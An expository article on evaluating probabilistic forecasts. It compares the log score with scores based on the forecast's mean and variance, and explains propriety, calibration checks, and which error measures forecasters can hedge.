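# Scoring probabilistic forecasts: negative log-likelihood compared with errors on the mean and variance

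## What it means to score a forecast that is a whole distribution

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to all the values an uncertain quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast names a single value. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives weather prediction, the Bank of England's inflation report and financial risk management as examples of their use. Meteorologists developed much of the method for checking these forecasts against events, a practice they call forecast verification.

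Once the event has happened, there are two common ways to score the forecast. The log score, also known as the negative log-likelihood, is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The other method uses only the forecast's mean and variance and measures how far these were from what happened. The two methods often agree, but the cases where they disagree bear on the suspicion that forecasts too close to the overall average can pass an evaluation based on means and variances alone. Testing this suspicion requires exact terms, most of which can be explained using a forecast of tomorrow's temperature.

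Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's high will be about 70 degrees Fahrenheit, give or take 4. The forecaster's predictive distribution gives the probabilities of all the possible highs. If it is a normal distribution, which is bell-shaped, its mean and variance determine it completely. The mean, 70, is the average of the possible highs, each weighted by its probability. The variance, 16, is the weighted average of their squared distances from the mean. Its square root, 4, is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in degrees. Temperature varies continuously, so any exact value has probability zero, and the forecast instead has a density, the probability per degree near a value. The density at 70 is about 0.10, which means there is roughly a 10 percent chance of a high within half a degree of 70. At 78 it is about 0.013.

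The mean and variance do not always determine a distribution. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive in the morning or in the evening. The day's high will be within about a degree of 66 if it arrives in the morning, and within about a degree of 74 if it arrives in the evening. The mean is 70 and the variance is close to 16, but a high of 70 is very unlikely.

Weather services publish both summary numbers and some of the detail behind them. NOAA's *NBM v4.3 Text Bulletin Card*, a key to the bulletins of a US government system that blends many weather models, lists a mean, a standard deviation and five percentiles for each daily maximum and minimum temperature. The actual temperature has a 10 percent chance of being at or below the 10th percentile. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-24* (2026), the daily maximum and minimum in the text bulletins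 of version 5.0 of the same system are the means of predictive distributions. Either number alone therefore omits the spread and shape of its distribution.

### One forecast, one outcome

Now suppose the high turns out to be 77. The bell-shaped forecast gave a 4 percent chance of a high of 77 or more. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) also uses tomorrow's temperature as an example, and points out that even an ideal forecaster will sometimes miss by a wide margin. We can't repeat the day to see how often the high reaches 77.

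The basic difficulty in scoring a probabilistic forecast is that the forecast is a distribution and the outcome is a single number. Gneiting and colleagues imagine each outcome as a random draw from nature's distribution, which an ideal forecaster would match every time. In practice, they write, nature's distribution "remains hypothetical", so an evaluation can use only the forecasts and the outcomes.

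*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that rain tomorrow is not a repeatable event, and that a record of outcomes alone cannot show whether those outcomes were random or determined in advance. The paper describes a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, with no feasible way to tell who belongs to which half. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of one half is then as good as any that an observer could compute, and no observation will refute it, although it is wrong about every person. A forecaster can therefore hope to match only the distribution of the outcome given some stated information, so a phrase like "the true distribution" needs to be qualified by that information.

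So the judgment has to rest on many cases. Across all the occasions on which a forecaster issued a 95 percent interval, about 95 percent of the outcomes should fall inside. A small sample can mislead, as Valentin found by simulating a perfect forecaster with only ten cases at a time. The forecaster looked overconfident in some runs and too cautious in others.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number S(F, y), which here is a penalty, so lower is better. The expected score S(F, G) is the average penalty for issuing F when outcomes come from the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G, so that a forecaster who believes G minimizes their expected penalty by reporting G. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

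The definition rules out scores that reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 percent and reports a probability p, and the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises. The forecaster does best by reporting that rain is certain, which has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 70 percent. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting certainty still has an expected penalty of 0.30. The squared penalty is the Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier's 1950 paper with the first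 attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. John McCarthy stated the general condition for such scores in 1956.

The log score is strictly proper, but the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the predictive distribution is only proper. The expected value of this squared distance is the variance of the true distribution G plus the squared difference between the two means. No forecast has a lower expected squared distance than G, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper because any forecast with the right mean does equally well, whatever its spread or shape.

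To compare two forecasters, we average the scores each received and prefer the lower average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better there. It requires both forecasters to have predicted exactly the same cases. Some places and seasons are easier to predict than others, so a mediocre forecaster where the weather is steady can easily have a better average than a good one where it is changeable.

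In the long run, a proper scoring rule ranks the ideal forecaster first. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Every real forecaster is imperfect, so the choice of score determines which faults count most heavily.

### The base-rate forecast and a running example

Good forecasts are calibrated and sharp. They are calibrated if, over many cases, outcomes behave like draws from the distributions issued for them. Sharpness is how concentrated those distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated.

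A forecast can easily be calibrated without being sharp. A base-rate forecast, which meteorologists call climatology, is the long-run distribution of outcomes, issued unchanged for every case. For example, Gneiting and Raftery suggest forecasting Seattle's high on the Fourth of July with a smoothed version of the local record of highs on that date. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same point about probabilities of events, noting that the overall frequency is always a reliable forecast but few people would call it informative.

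A small example with exact numbers will serve from here on. Let X be a signal that the forecaster sees beforehand and Y the outcome. Both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. One can build such a pair by setting

Y = 0.8X + 0.6E,

where E is standard normal noise, independent of X, that the forecaster never sees. The variance of Y is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, as it should be. Once X is known, the only uncertainty left comes from the noise, so the best forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0.8X and variance 0.36. The base-rate forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever X may be.

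For example, the high temperature on a given date might average 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and X might be a weather model's output on a standardised scale. When X is 1.5, the best forecast for someone who knows only X has a mean of 82 degrees and a standard deviation of 6. The base-rate forecast still has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who also knew E would know the temperature exactly.

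In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, an ideal forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere and a climatological forecaster ignored it. The correlation between that state and the outcome was about 0.71. A standard calibration test checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of their forecasts. Both forecasters passed this test over 10,000 simulated cases, so it could not distinguish them.

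### Pooled and case-by-case checks

A forecast that ignores all the evidence can do as well on a test as one that uses it perfectly, because of the way the test combines the cases.

A pooled check uses the entire record at once. It might compare the average outcome with the average forecast mean, compare the average squared error with the average predicted variance, or count how many outcomes fell inside their 95 percent intervals. Strictly, a case-by-case check would compare each forecast with the true distribution for that case, but nobody can observe that distribution. In practice, analysts group the cases by something known beforehand and check each group separately.

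In the running example one can calculate what each check would find for the base-rate forecast, which always has a variance of 1 and a 95 percent interval from −1.96 to 1.96:

| Cases | Average outcome | Average squared error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 99.9% |
| X = 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 97.3% |
| X = 2 | 1.6 | 2.92 | 72.6% |
| All cases pooled | 0 | 1.00 | 95.0% |

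In the bottom row, the mean is right, the squared errors match the predicted variance, and the intervals contain the share of outcomes they should. No other row is right in every column. The base-rate forecast is underconfident on ordinary days and badly overconfident on extreme ones, and these faults cancel in the total. The best forecast, by contrast, has an average squared error of 0.36 and 95 percent coverage at every value of X.

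Valentin regards this kind of cancellation as the worst failure for safety-critical systems and recommends sorting the cases by predicted uncertainty, typically into three, five or ten groups. That works for a forecaster who is overconfident when claiming to be sure and too cautious otherwise. It doesn't work for the base-rate forecast, which has the same variance every time, so all its cases land in one group and the check is a pooled check again. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) distinguishes "consistency", which is agreement at each level of stated uncertainty, from "adaptivity", which is agreement across features of the cases. When the stated uncertainty never varies, pooled calibration implies consistency but does not establish adaptivity. To catch the base-rate forecast, the evaluator has to sort by X or by something related to it, and may not have X. Another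 drawback of sorting is that each group holds only a fraction of the data.

An average score summarizes the whole record in a single number, but unlike a pooled check, it compares each outcome with its own forecast before averaging. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected average of a strictly proper score is lowest only if the forecaster issues the correct distribution of Y for practically every value of X. The evaluator doesn't need to sort the cases or even know X, but does need a rival forecast or a reference value, because the best achievable score is usually unknown. In the example, even the squared error of the mean distinguishes the two forecasters, at 0.36 against 1.00. Comparing each forecaster's squared errors with that forecaster's own predicted variance does not distinguish them, because the two match perfectly in both cases.

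### Many outcomes for one forecast

A forecast is usually scored against a single outcome, but a survey provides many. If a forecaster predicts that 60 percent of a population will answer yes to a question and 40 percent no, and a thousand people then answer it, we can observe the distribution of answers almost directly. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) uses scoring rules for single events and divergences to compare a predictive distribution with the observed distribution of a series of events.

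*Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) derives a divergence from any proper scoring rule S by subtracting the score that the observed distribution G would receive as a forecast of its own data. The divergence of a forecast F is then d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G). The subtracted term does not depend on the forecast, so the divergence ranks competing forecasts in the same order as the average score. Unlike the average score, the divergence is always zero when the forecast matches the observed distribution.

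The observed distribution still contains sampling error. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models predict poll results, calculates this error for a question that splits 60 to 40. With a random sample of 100 people, the typical error on each share is 4.9 percentage points, and quadrupling the sample halves it. By the same formula, the error with 1,000 people is about 1.5 points. Small subgroups have larger errors, so *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, estimates the human answers from the full datasets and never from the small samples it draws for testing the models.

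A thousand answers to one question establish the distribution for that question, but a forecaster may do well on one question by luck and badly on the next, so Bang and colleagues average over many questions. If the task is instead to predict each respondent's answer from age, region and party, each forecast is again scored against a single outcome. A simulator that gave the correct national shares for every respondent would match the survey's totals, but it would still be only a base-rate forecast of any one person's answer.

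## The log score and what it measures

The log score takes a single number from the forecast: the probability or density that it gave to what happened. If F is the forecast and y the outcome, the score is

S(F, y) = −ln f(y).

f(y) is the probability that F gave to y when the outcome comes from a list, such as rain or no rain, and the density of F at y when the outcome is continuous. A forecaster who gave rain a 70 percent chance gets a score of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The bell-shaped temperature forecast with a mean of 70 degrees and a standard deviation of 4 gets 2.31 if the high is 70 and 3.84 if the high is 77. Some authors use the logarithm to base 2 and give the score in bits, which multiplies every score by 1.44 and doesn't change how forecasts rank.

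### Origins

The log score comes from a method for fitting distributions to data. According to Jewson (2018, *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*), the statistician Ronald Fisher first used the likelihood for this purpose in 1912. The likelihood is the probability of all the observations under a given distribution, and Fisher proposed choosing the parameters that maximize it. Jewson argues that judging a forecaster is the same problem, with the forecasts in place of the fitted distribution and the outcomes in place of the sample.

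If the forecast errors are independent, the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the probabilities or densities given to each outcome. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the log scores, hence the name negative log-likelihood. Errors are often correlated, for instance when a weather model's forecasts are too warm for a week at a time. Jewson notes that a likelihood that allows for the correlation may then rank forecasters differently from the sum of their log scores.

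I. J. Good proposed the log score for forecasts in 1952. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, recount that Good also proposed making the budget of Britain's weather service depend on its score. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, recommended the log score to meteorologists under the name "ignorance". In machine learning, the score is usually called log loss, and its expected value cross-entropy.

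An average log score is easier to read after undoing the logarithm. Nelson (2016), in *Reduced perplexity*, shows that the result is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose those probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.63, but the one confident mistake pulls their geometric mean down to 0.43. A forecaster who said 50 percent every time would have a geometric mean of 0.50 and so a better log score.

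### Why honest forecasts have the best expected score

Suppose outcome i has true probability pᵢ and the forecast gives it probability qᵢ. The expected log score is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The term −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is and does not depend on the forecast. The term Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra penalty for using the forecast in place of the true distribution. To prove that the log score is strictly proper, we need to show that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the forecast equals the true distribution.

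The proof uses the fact that ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive number t, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = qᵢ/pᵢ gives

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the outcomes that can happen. The last step holds because the true probabilities add up to 1 and the forecast's add up to at most 1. The left side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is 1, which means that the forecast is the true distribution. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, calls the result Gibbs' inequality. For continuous outcomes the same argument works with integrals in place of sums, provided the entropy is finite.

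The argument doesn't need a true distribution, because the pᵢ can be the forecaster's beliefs. The proof then shows that the forecaster expects the lowest penalty from reporting those beliefs. Bröcker and Smith emphasize that whether a score is proper depends only on the score, so one can check it before seeing any data.

If the chance of rain is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected log score of 0.611, which is the entropy. A forecast of 50 percent has an expected log score of 0.693, and a forecast of 90 percent has 0.765. Both are wrong by 20 percentage points, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. Under the log score, the overconfident 90 percent forecast exceeds the entropy by nearly twice as much as the cautious 50 percent forecast.

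In the running example, where the signal X and the outcome Y have a correlation of 0.8, the best forecast has an expected log score of 0.908 and the base-rate forecast has 1.419. The difference of 0.511 is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. The density that the best forecast gives the outcomes is therefore about 1.67 times as high, in the geometric mean, as the density the base-rate forecast gives them. Ignoring X makes a forecaster's expected log score clearly worse.

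Like any proper score, it does so only by comparison, because nobody knows the entropy of real outcomes. Roulston and Smith describe a partial check that doesn't require another forecaster. Over many cases, a forecaster's average log score should equal the average entropy of their forecast distributions, which is the score they expected. But Roulston and Smith point out that climatological forecasts also satisfy this condition. In the running example, the base-rate forecast's entropy and average score are both 1.419. It therefore passes this check, as it passes the pooled check on the variance, even though this check uses the log score.

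### Code length and betting returns

Roulston and Smith explain the score as the length of a message. One person knows the outcome and sends it to another in zeros and ones, using a shared code based on the forecast. A good code uses short strings for likely outcomes and long strings for unlikely ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code uses −log₂ f bits for an outcome with forecast probability f, which is the log score to base 2.

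For example, suppose a forecast assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four kinds of weather. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the right lengths. If the forecast is correct, the average message is 1.75 bits long, compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores the probabilities. If the four kinds are actually equally likely, the same code needs 2.25 bits on average. The best code for that case needs 2 bits, and the extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

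The log score also measures betting returns, a connection that goes back to John Kelly's work in 1956. Suppose a bookmaker assigns probability gᵢ to outcome i and pays 1/gᵢ dollars for every dollar staked on it. A gambler stakes all their wealth, with a fraction fᵢ on outcome i. If outcome j happens, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by fⱼ/gⱼ. The logarithm of this ratio is the bookmaker's log score minus the gambler's. These logarithms add up over many rounds, so the gambler gets richer in the long run if their average log score is lower than the bookmaker's. Because the log score is strictly proper, a gambler who knows the true probabilities grows their wealth fastest by betting in proportion to them.

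Roulston and Smith use an event with a true probability of 25 percent to show how the log score can conflict with the Brier score. One model gives the event 5 percent and another gives it 47.5 percent. The 5 percent forecast is slightly closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, but its expected log score is worse by 0.17 bits. A bookmaker who set odds by the 5 percent model would pay 20 dollars per dollar bet on the event. A gambler who bet at those odds using the 47.5 percent model would multiply their wealth by 9.5 whenever the event happened and lose 45 percent whenever it didn't. In the long run, their wealth would grow by about 12.5 percent a round.

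Hagedorn and Smith (2009) turned this into a game called Weather Roulette, which expresses a forecaster's skill as an effective daily interest rate for audiences unused to thinking in bits. The interest rate is hypothetical, because real bookmakers keep a margin and few people bet all their wealth on each day's weather. But the calculation shows why the log score depends on ratios of probabilities. Cutting the probability of the actual outcome from 2 percent to 1 percent leaves the gambler with half as much money, just as cutting it from 80 to 40 percent does.

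### Locality

A score is local if the only part of the forecast it uses is the probability or density given to the actual outcome. The log score is local, but the Brier score for three or more outcomes is not, because it also depends on how the forecast divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under smoothness conditions, every proper local score for a continuous quantity is the log score up to a positive multiplier and a term that depends only on the outcome. The same is true for any list of three or more outcomes. Let s(x) be the penalty when the forecast gave the outcome probability x. A forecaster with beliefs pᵢ chooses probabilities qᵢ, which must add up to 1, to minimize the expected penalty Σ pᵢ s(qᵢ). If the minimum is at qᵢ = pᵢ, moving a little probability from one outcome to another there must not change the expected penalty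 to first order, so pᵢ s′(pᵢ) has to be the same for every outcome. With three outcomes, two of the probabilities can vary freely while the third makes up the total. The product x s′(x) must therefore be the same number for every x, which means s is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

The argument fails with two outcomes because each probability determines the other. The condition then only links x with 1 − x, and the squared penalty (1 − x)² satisfies it, so both the Brier score and the log score are local and strictly proper for forecasts of rain or no rain. Waghmare and Ziegel give a similar short proof for densities, and credit Shuford and colleagues with characterizing the log score in 1966.

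The theorem rules out the natural alternative of rewarding forecasters by the density itself instead of its logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery show that such a linear score encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the values they think most likely. If a forecaster believes the outcome is standard normal, reporting this belief gives an expected reward of 0.28. Claiming that the outcome is certain to lie within 0.1 of zero gives 0.40, although the claim will be wrong 92 percent of the time. Under the log score, the same claim has an infinite expected penalty.

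Other scores become possible if they can also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. The Hyvärinen score, for example, adds the second derivative of ln f(y) to half the square of its first derivative. Waghmare and Ziegel count it as local and strictly proper for suitably smooth densities. Multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change the score, so it works for models whose densities are known only up to a constant factor. But for the same reason, it depends little on how the forecast divides its probability between separate peaks. In the cold-front example, a forecast that gives morning and evening equal chances and one that gives them 90 and 10 percent have nearly the same Hyvärinen score, because their densities have nearly the same shape around each peak.

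### Should near misses count?

Bernardo argued that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value. Bröcker and Smith find this appealing at first sight, since it is hard to see why a forecaster's opinion of events that didn't happen should affect the score. Gneiting and Raftery consider this view debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have proposed scores that give credit for probability placed close to the outcome.

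In a soccer match, a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Suppose one forecaster gives a home win 10 percent, a draw 70 percent and an away win 20 percent, while another gives them 70, 10 and 20 percent. If the away team wins, both forecasters have a log score of 1.61. The ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, is 0.65 for the forecaster who favored the draw and 1.13 for the one who favored the home win.

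Wheatcroft (2021), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes that this sensitivity to distance serves the usual purposes of scoring. In two simulation experiments, the log score outperformed both the Brier score and the ranked probability score. More generally, a long record makes up for what a single match leaves out. If draws really are more common than home wins in such matches, many of the matches will end in draws, and the log score will favor the forecaster who expected them.

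The reply is less convincing when a forecast has gaps. Suppose the forecast for the day of the cold front consists of two equally likely bell curves, centered on 66 and 74 degrees, each with a standard deviation of half a degree. If the front stalls and the high is 70, the log score is about 32, compared with 2.3 for the single bell curve centered on 70. An evaluation of the mean would find no error. The two-peaked forecast beats the single bell curve by an average of 1.4 on days when it is right about the weather, so one stalled front cancels the gains from more than 20 such days. Waghmare and Ziegel call such penalties harsh because they don't depend on how close the rest of the forecast was. Whether the harshness is a fault depends on the use, since the forecast was terrible for someone planning for the exact chance of a 70-degree day but good for someone who only needed to know whether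 to expect frost.

Measurement error is a further reason to give credit for probability placed near the recorded value. If the thermometer is imprecise, the recorded high may differ from the true one. Bröcker and Smith suggest turning the forecast of the true temperature into a forecast of the reading, by blurring it with the instrument's known error, and then applying the score. The resulting score is still proper, though it may not be strictly proper, and it uses the density around the recorded value as well as at it. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of one degree, the penalty of 32 falls to 7.4.

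### Outcomes with zero probability

If a forecaster gives an outcome zero probability and it happens, the log score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average, however good the other forecasts were. In the betting game, the gambler loses everything because they staked nothing on the actual outcome, and in the message example, the code has no codeword for it.

Roulston and Smith accept the penalty and attribute the problem to the forecast. They invoke Cromwell's rule, under which only truly impossible events should be given zero probability. Weather forecasters often estimate an event's probability by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counting the runs that produce the event, which makes the rule easy to break. If none of 50 runs has a temperature below the seasonal average, the raw count gives a probability of zero. Roulston and Smith add one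 imaginary run and split it equally between the possible outcomes. The probability becomes 0.5/51, or about 1 percent, and the worst possible score is 4.6.

A more general protection is to mix the forecast with a small share of the base-rate forecast. With a share of 1 percent, every probability keeps at least 99 percent of its original size, so mixing raises the penalty by at most about 0.01. Each outcome also gets at least a hundredth of its base-rate probability, so the penalty can never exceed that of the base-rate forecast by more than ln 100, or about 4.6. Because the added penalty is so small, a forecaster who might occasionally be badly wrong should want this protection.

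Bröcker and Smith acknowledge that anyone who has to compare forecasters who insist on zero probabilities will need another score. By Bernardo's theorem, that score must be nonlocal. Extremely small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. A forecast of one in a million scores 13.8 when the event happens, which alone raises the average over 100 cases by 0.14. That is more than a quarter of the difference in score between the best forecast and the base-rate forecast in the running example.

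### Units and negative scores

A density is a probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit. One degree Celsius covers 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so a density per degree Celsius is 1.8 times as large. Converting the temperature forecasts to Celsius lowers every log score by ln 1.8, or 0.59. The forecast that scored 3.84 for a high of 77°F scores 3.25 after the conversion.

The shift is the same for all forecasters, so two analysts who measure the same quantity on different scales will always agree about which forecaster has the better average log score, and by how much. This also holds for nonlinear changes of scale, such as replacing rainfall with its logarithm, because the shift then varies from outcome to outcome but still doesn't depend on the forecast. Strimmer Lab points out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only divergence from a proper scoring rule that is unaffected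 by every such change of coordinates.

The percentage improvement in the log score depends on the units of the outcome. On the standardized scale of the running example, the best forecast lowers the log score from 1.419 to 0.908, an improvement of 36 percent. If one unit on that scale equals 10 degrees Fahrenheit, the scores in Fahrenheit are 3.722 and 3.211, an improvement of 14 percent. Only the difference between the scores, 0.511, is the same in both units.

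A log score for a density can also be negative. Suppose a forecast of someone's height has a mean of 1.75 meters and a standard deviation of 0.07 meters. Its density at the mean is 5.7 per meter, because nearly all the probability lies within a fraction of a meter, and the log score there is −1.74. If the same forecast is expressed in centimeters, the density is 0.057 per centimeter and the score is 2.86. We can't tell from either score alone whether the forecast is good. Log scores for a list of outcomes are never negative, since no probability exceeds 1, but they too are informative only when compared with other scores.

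### Spikes on repeated values

The log score has a more serious weakness when forecasters issue densities for a quantity that often takes exactly the same values. Rainfall is exactly zero on many days, and most instruments round their readings. A forecaster who notices the repeated values can improve their score by putting a very narrow spike of density on each one.

Suppose the outcome is exactly zero in 5 percent of cases. The forecaster moves 1 percent of the probability into a spike around zero and otherwise leaves the forecast as it was. This raises the log score by about 0.01 in the other 95 percent of cases. If the spike is a millionth of a unit wide, its density is 10,000, and the log score is −9.2 whenever the outcome is zero. Making the spike a thousand times narrower lowers that score by another 6.9 and the overall average by 0.35. By continuing to narrow the spike, the forecaster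 can lower the average without limit while learning nothing about when the outcome will be zero. The mean and variance of the forecast hardly change, so a score based on them hardly changes either.

This does not contradict the proof of strict propriety, which assumed that the true distribution has a density and a finite entropy. A distribution that puts positive probability on a single point has no density there, so no density forecast can be the best one. Holding back test data doesn't solve the problem. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) observes that models of digital images can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods on test data, because pixel values in new images are whole numbers too.

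Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*, describe a contest that tested whether machine-learning methods could give good probabilistic predictions as well as good single-number predictions. Gneiting and Raftery report that the log score's reward for artificially high densities emerged as a problem at the contest's workshop in Southampton in April 2005. To avoid it, they suggest restricting the possible outcomes to the values that the target actually takes, so that forecasters assign probabilities to them instead of densities. The alternative they suggest is a score based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS, for which a spike is worth no more than the probability inside it. A team that had won one of the contest's regression tasks also came to favor the CRPS, and warned that a proper score does not guarantee that a contest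 will find the best practical method.

Researchers who model images have mostly kept the log score and changed the data, adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each whole-number pixel value. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes this step, known as dequantization, as standard practice. A narrow spike then covers only a tiny share of the noisy values, and the low density over the rest of the interval raises the score. *Flow++* (2019) proves that the noise puts a lower limit on the expected log score. Let P(x) be the total probability that the density places between x and x + 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average log density over the interval is at most ln P(x). The expected log score on the noisy data is therefore at least as high as that of a forecast that assigns probability P(x)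 to each whole number x. Since P(x) can't exceed 1, neither expected score can fall below zero.

For rounded data, it is simpler to use the interval probability directly. If a station reports whole degrees, a reading of 77 means a high between 76.5 and 77.5, and the bell-shaped forecast gave this interval a probability of 0.0217. The log score is 3.83, almost the same as the 3.84 from the density, because the forecast is much wider than the rounding. The two calculations differ noticeably only when a forecast is narrow compared with one degree. A rainfall forecast needs both a probability for exactly zero and a density for all positive amounts. The log score then uses the probability on dry days and the density on wet ones, so a density spike at zero does not improve the score.

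## Errors on the mean and variance, and which of them can be gamed

Several formulas compare a forecast's mean μ and variance σ² with the outcome y. Some are improper, meaning that a false report can have a lower expected penalty than a true one. A forecaster can exploit such a formula deliberately, and a model trained to minimize it will move toward the false report even if no one intends it.

Most of what follows uses the formula for the expected squared error. If the outcomes really have mean m and variance v, it is

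E(y − μ)² = v + (μ − m)².

### Squared error of the mean

The simplest measure, (y − μ)², is lowest on average when μ is the true mean, but it ignores the forecast's variance. If tomorrow's high has a true mean of 70 degrees and a variance of 16, forecasters who say "70, give or take 1" and "70, give or take 40" both have an expected penalty of 16.

Other measures of the mean have the same blind spot. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, describes all the scores for which the true mean is the best report. Each one comes from a convex curve φ, and the penalty is the height of the curve above its own tangent:

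φ(y) − φ(μ) − φ′(μ)(y − μ).

Choosing φ(y) = y² gives the squared error. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) shows why reporting the true mean m minimizes the expected penalty for every member of the family. Reporting μ instead of m raises the expected penalty by φ(m) − φ(μ) − φ′(μ)(m − μ), which is positive because a strictly convex curve lies above its tangents.

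The absolute error |y − μ| is not in this family, because its expected value is lowest at the median. Lindgren (2026) notes in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that many applied papers nevertheless compute it from the forecast's mean. For example, a wait that averages one hour and is equally likely to end at every moment, however long it has already lasted, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and a median of 0.69. A forecaster who gives the mean as 0.69 hours instead of 1 lowers the expected absolute error from 0.74 to 0.69. Lindgren doubts that this matters much in practice, because means and medians are usually close.

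### Dividing by the variance, or adding it

An error of 8 degrees seems more forgivable from a forecaster who said "give or take 8" than from one who said "give or take 2". Dividing the squared error by the predicted variance, (y − μ)²/σ², makes this allowance. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation II*, a set of lecture slides, asks whether a forecaster can hedge this measure. The expected penalty is

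(v + (μ − m)²)/σ²,

which falls toward zero as σ² grows. In the temperature example, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 1, and a forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 40 has 0.01. With enough variance even the mean hardly matters. A forecast of 30 degrees, give or take 400, also has an expected penalty of 0.01. There is no best report, because more variance always helps.

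The opposite approach is to add the variance as a penalty for vagueness, which gives (y − μ)² + σ². Gneiting and Raftery identify this as the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians developed in the 1990s to choose between fitted models. Lindgren thinks its appeal lies in its resemblance to squared bias plus variance, the usual breakdown of an estimator's error. But that reading assumes the forecast's variance is the true one. The expected penalty is really

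v + (μ − m)² + σ²,

so the uncertainty counts twice, once as the outcomes reveal it and once as the forecaster states it. The forecaster controls only the second, and does best to report the right mean with a variance of zero. The honest temperature forecast has an expected penalty of 32, while a forecaster who claims to be certain of 70 degrees has 16.

Overconfidence can even make up for a worse mean. In the running example, the best forecast has a variance of 0.36 and an expected penalty of 0.72. A forecast whose mean is always half a unit too high, but whose variance is zero, has an expected penalty of only 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61.

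An evaluator can arrive at the same formula by accident. Drawing many values from the forecast and averaging their squared errors gives (y − μ)² + σ². An evaluator who scores each run of a weather model separately, or each simulated survey respondent, therefore favors models whose runs or respondents all agree. Gneiting and Raftery consider an equivalent score, written in terms of the forecast's quantiles, and find that it can be hedged in the same way.

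### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

Adding the logarithm of the variance repairs the first of these two measures. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is

(y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ².

The first term falls as the reported variance σ² grows, and the second rises. If A = v + (μ − m)² is the expected squared error, the expected score is A/σ² + ln σ². Its slope with respect to σ² is −A/σ⁴ + 1/σ², which is zero when σ² = A. The expected score is then 1 + ln A, which is lowest when μ = m and A = v. Only reporting the true mean and the true variance therefore gives the best expected score.

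The intermediate step also matters when the forecast mean is wrong. If a forecast of the high is always 3 degrees too warm and the true variance is 16, the best variance to report is 16 + 3² = 25, the true variance plus the squared error in the mean.

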